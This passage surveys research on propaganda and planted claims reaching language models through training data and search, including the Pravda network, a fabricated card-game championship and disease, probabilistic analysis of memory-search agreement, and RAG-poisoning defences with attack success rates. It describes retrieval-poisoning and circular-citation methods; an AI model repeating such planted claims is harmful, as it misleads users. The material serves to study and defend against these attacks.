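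Some developers try to remove propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages built by the Latvian company Tilde. The developers excluded known propaganda sites but still found pro-Kremlin text in the remaining Russian data, so they also removed whole groups of documents on topics including geopolitics, history and war. This second step removed about 5% of the Russian documents, presumably including some accurate ones.

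### Pravda links on Wikipedia and in chatbots

The Pravda network's pages have also reached Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, from March 2025, counts 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian-language pages had 922 of the links, Ukrainian 580 and English 133. Many of the links were citations for biographies or chronologies of the war, so the count does not measure how many false statements they introduced. Any false statements that did enter Wikipedia could reach language models through both training and live search.

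For the same investigation, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about content from a Pravda site. All four passed it on without a warning, even though some of the pages they cited described the network as an influence operation.

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Its report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), found that the ten chatbots it tested repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5% of the chatbots' answers repeated the false claim, 48.2% identified it as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive.

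NewsGuard's summary says the network infiltrated chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning data they find through search. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported the same study as evidence that the articles had entered the models' training data. The study can't show that, because it recorded only answers from chatbots with search.

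### Why the rates range from 5% to 70%

In October 2025 the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* published a reply. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, had put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those answers used the links to support the claim.

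Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard, including one about whether Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social. Three covered famous claims that journalists had widely debunked, such as that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The last five were about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

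The easier questions explain only part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Each question produced 32 answers, so NewsGuard's five questions produced 160. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those 160, their rate would have been 13%. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, and the others may have done worse. Timing could matter too, because Alyukov and colleagues ran their test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, when a search tool could find the report and news coverage of it.

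Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts or its rules for classifying answers. They also object that NewsGuard mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The Decoder's breakdown lists the flagged answers separately, so this objection may not apply to the 33% figure, but nobody can check this without the classification rules.

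Later studies asked different questions again, and several counted links to Russian sources instead of false answers.

| Study | Questions | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from the Pravda network | Answer repeats the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, from famous claims to obscure ones | Answer supports the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions on the war in Ukraine, in five languages | Answer cites a Russian state-linked source | 18% |
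| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Answer repeats the claim, with or without a warning | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 54 questions on Latvia's 2026 election | Answer cites a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that the wording of a question made a large difference to how often Russian state-linked sources appeared in answers. They appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to questions that assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for one. Only two links in all 300 answers led to the Pravda network.

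The highest rates come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for disinformation risk. It deliberately used claims that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream news hardly covers. It counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the model attributed the claim to the Russian government or warned that it was unconfirmed. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%. Counting only the answers that presented the claim as true lowers the rates to about 34% for Mistral and 20% for Claude.

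### Whether data voids explain the links

Alyukov and colleagues think chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly because of data voids, which are topics with few reliable pages. None of the 96 answers about famous claims linked to a Pravda site, compared with 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 of the 160 answers about details from Pravda stories. The researchers argue that if the network had influenced the models broadly, the links would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

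Someone can fill a data void on purpose, so the presence of a void does not rule out manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network targets voids this way, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not other media cover the subject. They describe their study as preliminary.

Their evidence is about live search, although the grooming theory is partly about training. When a model repeats a claim it learned in training, its answer doesn't link to the source. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to a Pravda site. It may have learned those claims from its training data, found them on other websites or guessed wrong. The data-void explanation may well account for the links without explaining most of the false answers.

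GDI's example of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine, illustrates a data void. In July 2026, Russian state media reported that Russian forces had taken the village, which GDI says had not happened. GDI asked models about the report soon afterwards, when it was too recent to be in their training data. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and reported finding no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

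GDI then blocked 191 sites from Claude's search results. Before the block, 30 of 34 answers drew on those sites; afterwards only one did. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, with 10 before the block and 13 after. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, but blocking a site does not remove copies of its claim from other sites.

In *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources linked to hostile states most often on well-documented topics, so data voids explain less of what happened there. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of these citations, far less than Russian state media and institutions that operate openly. Answers to factual questions were mostly accurate, according to Propastop's *AI as a conduit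 for Russian propaganda* (2026), so a citation of this kind often came with a correct answer.

A well-documented topic can still have few reliable pages in a particular language, which might explain some of the gap between Russian and Latvian answers. The search system also matters. Propastop reports that, for questions in Russian, Gemini cited sources linked to hostile states in 57.5% of answers, while OpenAI's search did so in 16.8%. Shortly before the election, Claude almost stopped citing two Russian state outlets.

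### The card-game champion

Ron Stoner supplied the only answer in a data void by inventing a world championship for 6 Nimmt!, a real card game that, as far as he knew, had none. He bought the domain 6nimmt.com for about $12 and posted a press release, written with a language model, about winning the title in Munich in January 2025. He then added a paragraph to the game's Wikipedia article that cited the new site. The whole process took about twenty minutes.

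Several leading models then named Stoner as world champion. The trick relied on what Stoner calls circular citation. Stoner had written both the press release and the Wikipedia text, and each appeared to support the other. A search tool that returns both pages gives the model one person's invention twice. The hotel owner at Ellsmoor would get the same effect by adding 1787 to a Wikipedia article and citing the hotel's page.

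Stoner set out to test live search and only predicted that the claim would enter training data. The prediction is reasonable, because the paragraph stayed on Wikipedia for over a year, long enough to be in the copies that developers train on. But one paragraph and one press release give a model very few exposures to the claim. Stoner describes no test with search turned off, which could have shown whether any of the models had already learned it. Someone removed the Wikipedia paragraph within minutes of Stoner's account of the test going online, but copies of Wikipedia from the previous year still contain it.

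Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania to study how false information gets into AI systems. Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026) dates the first two blog posts about it to 15 March 2024 and two preprints, papers without peer review, to the following weeks. Although one preprint thanked a professor at the fictional "The Starfleet Academy", several popular chatbots presented the disease as real, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The newsletter aicentral reports that a peer-reviewed paper later cited it too. That gave crawlers and search tools a more respectable source to collect. The chatbots' answers alone don't show whether they had learned about the disease in training or found it by searching.

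### Whether any page has taken both routes

No public case shows that the same model both learned a particular planted or propaganda page and later retrieved it. The table lists what researchers have shown for each case.

| Case | Archived | Learned | Retrieved | Repeated in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT laboratory article | Yes | Yes, by Llama 3.1 405B Base | Not tested | Not tested |
| RRN | Yes | No sign of it | Not tested | Not tested |
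| Glassbridge news pages | Without their text | No sign of it | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pravda network | Yes | Not tested | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese state texts | Yes | Yes, by commercial models | Not tested | Not traced to particular texts |
| Card-game championship | Likely, not checked | Predicted | Yes | Yes |
| Bixonimania | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

The gap exists partly because researchers can best test memory in open base models, which usually have no search tool. The chatbots that do search are mostly closed, and their answers mix material from training with search results. Waight and colleagues showed that phrase completion also works on commercial models, so researchers could use it to test whether a chatbot can recite a page that it also cites.

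Li and colleagues came closest to connecting the two routes, training and live search. They had four models search their state media articles, all of which came from a common training collection. One of the models was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of the model that recited the RT article. They then asked the models which country various disputed territories belong to. Articles from one country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. Retrieval from state media reduced agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and increased it in 2, while retrieval from Wikipedia increased it in 7 of 8.

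The models may have trained on some of these articles, but Li and colleagues did not test which ones the models had learned. Putting the articles in the prompt still changed the models' answers, so any earlier training on the articles had evidently not settled those answers.

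## What agreement between memory and search is worth

No public case shows a model learning a planted page and then retrieving it, but simple probability is enough to calculate how much such a case would weaken agreement between memory and search as evidence. The same calculation can be used to judge defences that compare a model's memory with retrieved pages.

### The value of one report and of two

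A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A person who sees the evidence multiplies the odds by this ratio:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose a user doesn't know whether the Ellsmoor bathhouse opened in 1787. Suppose also that the model's answer from memory is 1787 with probability $a$ if that year is correct and $b$ if it isn't, and that search gives 1787 with the same probabilities. If $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, one report of 1787 has a likelihood ratio of $0.8/0.2 = 4$. It moves a user from even odds to odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

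If memory and search are independent, both state a true claim with probability $a^2$ and a false one with probability $b^2$. The ratio for their agreement is

$$\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^2 = 16$$

which takes the user from even odds to a probability of 0.94.

If memory and search both faithfully repeat one source, they always give the same answer. The probability that both state a claim is $a$ if it is true and $b$ if it is false, so the ratio is still $a/b = 4$ and the second report adds no evidence.

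A user can seldom tell which situation applies. Let $s$ be the chance that both reports derive from one source. Weighting the two situations by their chances gives

$$\frac{s\,a + (1-s)\,a^2}{s\,b + (1-s)\,b^2}$$

At $s = 0.5$ this is $(0.40 + 0.32)/(0.10 + 0.02) = 6$. The table gives other values.

| Chance of a shared source, $s$ | Both state the claim if true | Both state it if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability from even odds |
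|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.640 | 0.040 | 16 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.656 | 0.056 | 11.7 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.680 | 0.080 | 8.5 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.720 | 0.120 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 4 | 0.80 |

The ratio falls fastest when $s$ is small. Independent reports seldom contain the same mistake, so even a small chance of a shared source makes false agreement much more common. When $s$ rises from 0 to 0.1, agreement becomes 2.5% more common on true claims and 40% more common on false ones.

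The effect is stronger for a date, because there are many possible wrong years and two independent mistakes would rarely produce the same one. If $b$ is 0.02 for a particular wrong year, independent agreement has a ratio of 1,600, but a 10% chance of a shared source cuts it to about 278. Shared sources then account for 85% of false agreements, so two reports with the same unusual error probably have a common origin.

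Estimating $s$ means deciding whether two reports come from separate first-hand work. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes rules for judging this from cited pages. The rules count different channels of one organisation as a single source. But there is no list of the pages behind a model's memory, and the measured overlaps between crawls and search results vary too widely to give a value for $s$.

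### When someone chooses the false claim

The formula assumes that sharing is equally likely for true and false claims. Someone who plants a false claim breaks this assumption by working to have it repeated.

Let $g$ be the chance, if the claim is false, that a planter has put it where the search tool will return it. Let $m$ be the chance that this planter has also got it into the model's memory. If the planter has managed both, memory and search both state the claim. If the planter has reached only search, memory states the claim with its usual probability $b$. The chance of agreement on a false claim becomes

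$$g\,[m + (1-m)\,b] + (1-g)\,[s\,b + (1-s)\,b^2]$$

and the chance of agreement on a true claim stays the same.

Suppose ordinary sharing is rare, with $s = 0.02$, and planters are responsible for half of the false claims of this kind, so $g = 0.5$. That share is far too high for most subjects, but possible for an obscure one in which somebody has a commercial or political interest. The search result alone now has a ratio of $0.8/0.6 = 1.33$, which gives a probability of 0.57. The table shows the effect of memory agreeing with it.

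| Chance that the planter also reached memory, $m$ | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Probability from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.55 |

If the planter can't reach the training data, agreement from memory roughly quadruples the odds that the claim is true. If the planter always reaches it, agreement leaves the user slightly less sure than the search result alone did, because honest reports sometimes differ and planted ones never do. With $m = 1$ and $g$ above about 0.63, agreement becomes evidence against the claim.

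For one page on a hotel's website, $m$ is probably small. For a claim repeated across many sites, $m$ is harder to guess, since nobody knows how many planted pages it takes to teach a model a false belief.

A low average overlap between training data and search results does not rule out high overlap on the questions that planters target. Suppose they target one question in 1,000 and achieve complete overlap on those questions. If the overlap on all other questions is 2%, the average rises only to about 2.1%, although agreement on the targeted questions may be worth almost nothing as evidence.

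### How many reports a group of copies is worth

A model may have learned a date from several pages, and a search may return several more. For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent reports that such a group is equivalent to. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits the formula to the decision theorists Clemen and Winkler.

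Suppose that $k$ estimates each have error variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(k-1)\rho]}{k}$$

The average of $n$ independent estimates would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reports:

$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Three travel sites with $\rho = 0.6$ are worth $3/2.2 = 1.36$ independent reports. A hundred such sites are worth 1.66, and no number of them can be worth more than $1/\rho = 1.67$.

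The formula nearly reproduces the result for memory and search. Two reports that are identical with probability $s$ and otherwise independent have a correlation of exactly $s$. With $s = 0.5$, they are worth $2/1.5 = 1.33$ independent reports. If each independent report multiplies the odds by 4, this gives $4^{1.33} \approx 6.3$, compared with the exact value of 6. The formula is slightly high because yes-or-no reports don't have normally distributed errors.

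Shao and colleagues calculated the exact values for yes-or-no reports in an artificial setting. Two sources each form a view of a hidden fact, and three reports pass on each source's view with occasional random errors. Each report on its own is right 65% of the time. They varied the correlation between reports from the same source and compared three simple rules with the exact answer. The first rule counts all six reports as independent, the second uses only the earliest report from each source, and the third gives each source one vote, decided by the majority of its reports. The error in the table is the average squared difference between a rule's probability and the exact one.

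| Correlation | Worth of three agreeing reports, by formula | Exact worth | Error if every report counts | Error using each source's earliest report | Error using each source's majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 1.70 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

"Count each source once" is therefore good advice for copies and poor advice for reports that merely share some background. At a correlation of 0.3, using only the earliest report does more damage than ignoring the correlation altogether. The majority rule does better because it uses the later reports to correct random mistakes in the first. (These are calculations about the rules. Whether language models follow such a rule is a separate question.)

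Repeated reports from one source help only with mistakes in passing on what the source contains. If the hotel's page has a smudged scan of an old poster, three people who read it separately are more likely to get the printed date right than one, but they can't tell whether the printer had it wrong. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, states the limit in terms of information. If $\Theta$ is the fact in question, $E$ the original evidence and $Y$ any collection of reports made only from $E$, then

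$$I(\Theta; Y) \le I(\Theta; E)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. More reports can bring the left side closer to the right side but never above it.

Bara had language-model agents read made-up documents and report estimates, which a formula then combined as if they were independent. With one report, the range it produced contained the true value 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same evidence, it did so only 26.3% of the time, because the range had shrunk far more than the evidence justified. The problem went away when Bara kept the number of reports fixed but spread them over more separate pieces of evidence. The agents' reading errors were also strongly correlated (0.72), so reading a source several times helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

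### Combining estimates when the correlation is unknown

The formula for the effective number of reports requires a value for $\rho$, which engineers who combine sensor readings often don't know. For example, one robot may send its position to a second, which uses it to estimate its own position and sends that estimate back. The estimate looks like new information to the first robot, but it is partly based on that robot's own measurement. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating such estimates as independent makes the result overconfident, and recommends a method called covariance intersection.

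Suppose estimates $x_A$ and $x_B$ have error covariances $P_A$ and $P_B$. For a single number, the covariance is just the variance, and its inverse is the precision. For independent estimates, the usual method adds the two precisions. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them instead, with a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1:

$$P^{-1} = \omega P_A^{-1} + (1-\omega)P_B^{-1}$$

$$x = P\,[\omega P_A^{-1}x_A + (1-\omega)P_B^{-1}x_B]$$

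The engineer chooses $\omega$ to make the combined uncertainty as small as possible. The weights sum to one, so information present in both estimates can't count twice. Jürgen Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, gives the simplest example, in which two estimates each have a variance of 1. If they are independent, combining them gives a variance of 0.5. If they are copies, 0.5 is wrong because the second estimate adds no information. Covariance intersection gives 1, which is safe in both cases.

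The method wastes information that is truly independent. *State Estimation* (2026) calls it pessimistic because it treats all the data as fully correlated. For a single number, it can do no better than keep the more precise of the two estimates. It can still improve on both estimates of a position when each is more precise in a different direction. Suppose robot A knows its east–west position with a variance of 1 and its north–south position with a variance of 4, while robot B's estimate of A's position has these variances reversed. Equal weights give a variance of 1.6 in both directions, so the total falls from 5 to 3.2. If the estimates were independent, the ordinary method would reduce the total to 1.6.

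The same caution applied to the bathhouse means giving each report half its weight on the odds:

$$4^{0.5} \times 4^{0.5} = 4$$

The user keeps the probability at 0.80, the value for one report. This is correct if memory and search shared a source, but too low if they were independent, in which case it should be 0.94.

That probability is still too high if someone planted the claim. In the worst case above, the right probability was 0.55, because the search result alone had a ratio of 1.33 instead of 4. Covariance intersection guards against an unknown correlation but assumes that the stated accuracy of each estimate is correct, so a user who suspects planting also has to give the single report less weight.

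A user who knows something about the errors can recover part of the loss. Shao and colleagues mention a variant, split covariance intersection, that separates the part of the error known to be independent from the part whose correlation is unknown. In the bathhouse example, an article by a historian who went through the council's minutes after the model's training cutoff would deserve nearly full weight, even if the user didn't know where the model learned its date.

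### Defences that compare pages with memory

TrustRAG and AstuteRAG both ask a model's memory to help judge retrieved text, but they do it in different ways.

TrustRAG, a system by Zhou and colleagues, first sorts the retrieved pages into two groups by meaning and discards a group whose pages are suspiciously alike, because attackers often generate several versions of one text. The model then writes one passage from memory, compares it with the remaining pages, and answers from its memory or the retrieved text, whichever it finds more reliable.

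The two steps deal with different attacks. Zhou and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions from the Natural Questions collection. When all the retrieved pages were planted, the attack succeeded 98% of the time without a defence, 6% after the grouping step and 2% after both steps. When only one in five was planted, there was no suspicious group to find, and the rates were 73%, 50% and 9%. The comparison with memory therefore accounted for most of the reduction against a single planted page. The model's memory was a good basis for comparison, since the model could answer 70% of the questions correctly without any pages.

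AstuteRAG, the system of Wang and colleagues, gives an answer more support when more passages agree on it and when memory agrees with retrieved pages. A claim from a source used in both training and search can gain support in both ways. The system labels each passage as coming from memory or retrieval, but the label doesn't show where the claim began. Removing the labels lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy only slightly, from 59.2% to 58.6%.

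One of Wang and colleagues' examples shows that AstuteRAG can reach the right answer when the model's memory and a retrieved page share an error. Asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model answered Zachary Levi from memory, and a retrieved passage supported this. Four other passages gave the right answer, Jason Lee. The model gave Jason Lee 95% confidence and Zachary Levi 25%. This correction depended on the other retrieved passages, and in a data void there may be no passages with the right answer.

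In the bathhouse example, comparing memory with search can do harm. Suppose the model has learned 1787 from the travel blog, and the search returns the hotel's page, which matches that date, and the town council's page, which contradicts it. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence whose last step has a model answer the question from memory and then drop pages that strongly contradict the answer, unless they show signs of a legitimate update. This would keep the false page and could remove the true one. If the model is unsure of its answer, the defence keeps every page, so it neither harms nor helps when the model doesn't remember the date. The study explicitly excludes poisoned training data.

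Within that limit, the memory check helps. When attackers reworded their pages to get past an earlier filter, the check cut their success rate on Natural Questions from 32% to 15%.

Zhurekbay and colleagues ran both defences on six models and found that protection depends heavily on the model. The table shows how often their attack, which mentions the right answer and explains it away, succeeded on 100 questions from Natural Questions.

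| Model | No defence | TrustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 53% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 48% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 41% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 36% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60% | 26% | 62% |

AstuteRAG nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.2 but made no useful difference on DeepSeek-V4-flash. TrustRAG did much worse here than in Zhou and colleagues' own tests. Against a simpler attack that both teams tried on Llama 3.1 8B, TrustRAG cut the success rate from 73% to 9% in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but only from 56% to 47% in Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests. Zhurekbay and colleagues' result is close to what Zhou and colleagues found with the grouping step alone, so the teams may have run the memory step differently.

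The attackers in all these experiments left the training data alone, so $m$ was zero, which is the best case for a defence based on memory. Outside such tests, the defence still works for pages newer than the training cutoff and for well-known facts that the model learned from many separate pages. It also protects against the model's own errors. If a model recalls a date and then finds it on a page, the model probably didn't invent the date, even if it first learned the date from that page.

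### If most shared sources are accurate

Shared sources may do little harm in practice, because the sources that appear widely in both training data and search results are mostly good. A model that learned a date from a careful encyclopedia article and then retrieves the same article will usually be right.

When $s = 1$, the ratio is $a/b$, so a better source makes the answer more reliable. With $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.05$, the ratio is 19, and a user who started at even odds reaches 0.95. That is enough for many everyday questions, but the user would have reached 0.95 from the article alone.

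The harm comes from treating the agreement as extra evidence. Two independent reports of this quality would have a combined ratio of 361, which gives a probability above 0.997 that the answer is right. If a system accepts 1,000 answers because memory and search agree, that probability implies about 3 mistakes. But if each pair shares a source, 50 of the answers will be wrong. The agreement can't help find them, because memory and search agree just as fully on the 50 wrong answers as on the 950 right ones.

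A similar problem arises with juries. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority of independent jurors who are each right more often than not becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Bara describes a 2004 model by the philosophers Dietrich and List in which all the jurors judge from the same body of evidence. The guarantee can then fail because the shared evidence can mislead even perfectly competent jurors, and adding jurors doesn't correct this, even if the evidence is usually good.

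The objection also relies on an average over all subjects. Someone who plants material on the web chooses the subject, and has the most to gain where there is no careful encyclopedia article.

### What disagreement still tells

Disagreement doesn't suffer from double counting. If search gives 1787 and memory gives another year, they can't both be faithful copies of one source, so only the independent case remains:

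$$\frac{(1-s)\,a\,(1-a)}{(1-s)\,b\,(1-b)}$$

The chance of a shared source cancels out. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, the ratio is 1, so the user is back at even odds. A user who had seen only the search result would have been at 0.80, so the conflict removes confidence that the page did not justify.

Wang and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. When memory and retrieved text conflicted, each was right about half the time. But AstuteRAG chose the correct one in about 80% of the conflicts, so the passages must contain useful clues besides whether each answer came from memory or search.

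Where planting is likely, disagreement is evidence against the page. With $s = 0.02$, $g = 0.5$ and a 10% chance that the planter also reached memory, a search result that memory contradicts has a ratio of 0.36. A user who started at even odds should then give the result a probability of 0.26, compared with 0.80 if memory had agreed.

A conflict can also come from a corrected page or a faulty memory, so defences have to allow for updates, which an attacker can exploit. Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested an attack that presents the false answer as a recent correction. On GPT-5.2, it still succeeded 69–74% of the time against TrustRAG, depending on the question set, but only 4–8% against AstuteRAG.

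## How language models treat repeated evidence from one source

Probability theory gives the right weight for two reports that share a source, but language models may not use it. Several experiments from 2026 measured how models treat repeated evidence. Most put all the reports in the prompt, so the researchers knew exactly which report copied which.

### How common copies are in the news

Search tools and training crawlers both collect many copies of the same text. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, drew 200,000 English articles at random from CC-News, a public collection of news pages, and split the opening of each into overlapping runs of five words. They found that 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet, counting two articles as near-copies if the Jaccard similarity of their runs was at least 0.6. The true share is higher, because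 the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so left out many of the near-copies.

They also labelled 150 of the matched pairs by hand, with help from an AI assistant. In 52 pairs both outlets had run the same news-agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, and in 22 they had licensed the same material. Another eight came from press releases and one from a site that republishes other outlets' articles. The remaining 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login pages.

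### Three reprints instead of one report

Metales and colleagues tested how such copies affect a model's judgement. They invented people and made up claims about them, such as that Ta Tasken was born in Lima, so no model could have learned the answers in training. Four models acted as fact-checkers, reading reports from invented newspapers and then answering True or False. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

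| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Three reports in different words | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
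| Three reports in different words, with a note that they are rewrites | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Ten identical reports | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. They accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the figures measure how persuasive the reports were, not how well the models detect lies.

If identical reports are reprints, three should persuade a model about as much as one. But three were far more persuasive than one for the two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after a single report, so extra copies could have little effect. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 0.64 with one report to 0.76 with three identical ones was not statistically significant. Three differently worded reports, however, persuaded it every time, even though nothing in the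 prompt showed that the newspapers had checked the claim separately.

A note saying that the reports came from one wire story made no significant difference to the small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of claims after a single report without the note, but rejected every claim with it, including all the true claims about invented people. The note therefore worked as a warning against the claim, rather than just leading the model to treat three reports as one. When the prompt also allowed the answer Unsure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for every claim with the note, which is the best answer to an unconfirmed report about a stranger.

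Ten copies of a report persuaded the small models less than three did, and Metales and colleagues found no full explanation. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which accepted 93% of the claims when the prompt held three copies and seven unrelated reports.

A model's existing knowledge of a fact reduced the effect of copies, whether they made a false claim or reported a genuine update. For false claims about well-known facts, three copies raised phi4's acceptance from 7% to 24% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%. Phi4 accepted only 20% of genuine updates to known facts when given three copies.

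### Repeated text and additional sources

When a second newspaper carries the same text as the first, it adds another source and also repeats the words. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested these two effects separately in 13 open models. Each prompt contained tables about a fictional person, building or event that disagreed on one detail, and the model had to choose between the two values. When each value appeared in one table, most models preferred a government source to a newspaper, and either to a private person or a social media user.

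Schuster and colleagues then tested a government source against social media in three ways. When two users each supplied an identical table, the preference moved by an average of 33.9 percentage points compared with one user and one table. When a single table named both users as its source, it moved by 6.2 points. When the same user's table appeared twice, it moved by 30.0 points. Most of the effect therefore came from repeating the table rather than from adding a second user.

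This seems to conflict with the newspaper experiment, where three copies from one outlet did not lead Llama 3.2 to accept any claim. Schuster and colleagues tested the same 3-billion-parameter model and found that repetition from one source did change its preference. The tasks may explain the difference. Schuster and colleagues required models to pick one of two values, so repetition could tip the choice even if neither value was convincing, while Metales and colleagues allowed models to reject the claim.

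Telling the models that repetition alone should not influence their choice weakened its effect, but in most cases they still departed from their original ranking of sources. Training worked better. When Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, and added a prompt about credibility, the effect of repetition fell by 78–79% on types of source absent from the training.

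### Recognising a shared source without using it

Larger models often handle an exact repeat correctly, but have more trouble with two different texts based on the same evidence. Such texts are common in medicine, because one clinical trial can lead to several papers. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models count each paper or each trial as separate evidence.

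One of the researchers' cases is the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraine. They first give the model the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then add either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE. Only ARISE adds independent support, though the later analysis of STRIVE may contain useful detail.

In three cases, GPT-5.5 was shown two additions to a first report, one independent and one a later analysis of the same trial, and had to pick the independent one. It was right in all ten calls for each case. In a separate task, it was shown the first report with only the later analysis and had to assess the evidence for the claim. It marked the analysis as independent corroboration in all five calls for each case. In 45 other calls, where the added text was an exact repeat or nothing was added, it never reported new evidence.

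GPT-5.5 did the two tasks in separate conversations, so it could not use its first answer in the second task. It was also asked directly about independence in the first task, but had to consider it as part of a wider judgement in the second. Even so, being able to recognise a shared trial did not ensure that GPT-5.5 would take it into account.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a wider version of this gap. They gave 12 open models logic puzzles, each with a proposed solution that broke at least one rule. When the models only had to check the solutions and had space to work through them, 11 of the 12 rejected at least 90%. But when the models had to solve the puzzles themselves, with the same solutions included in the prompt, they adopted 93–100% of the ones they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted every faulty solution, even though it had rejected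 all of them when checking.

A model's correct answer about whether two pages share a source doesn't show an engineer how the model will weigh those pages in its next answer.

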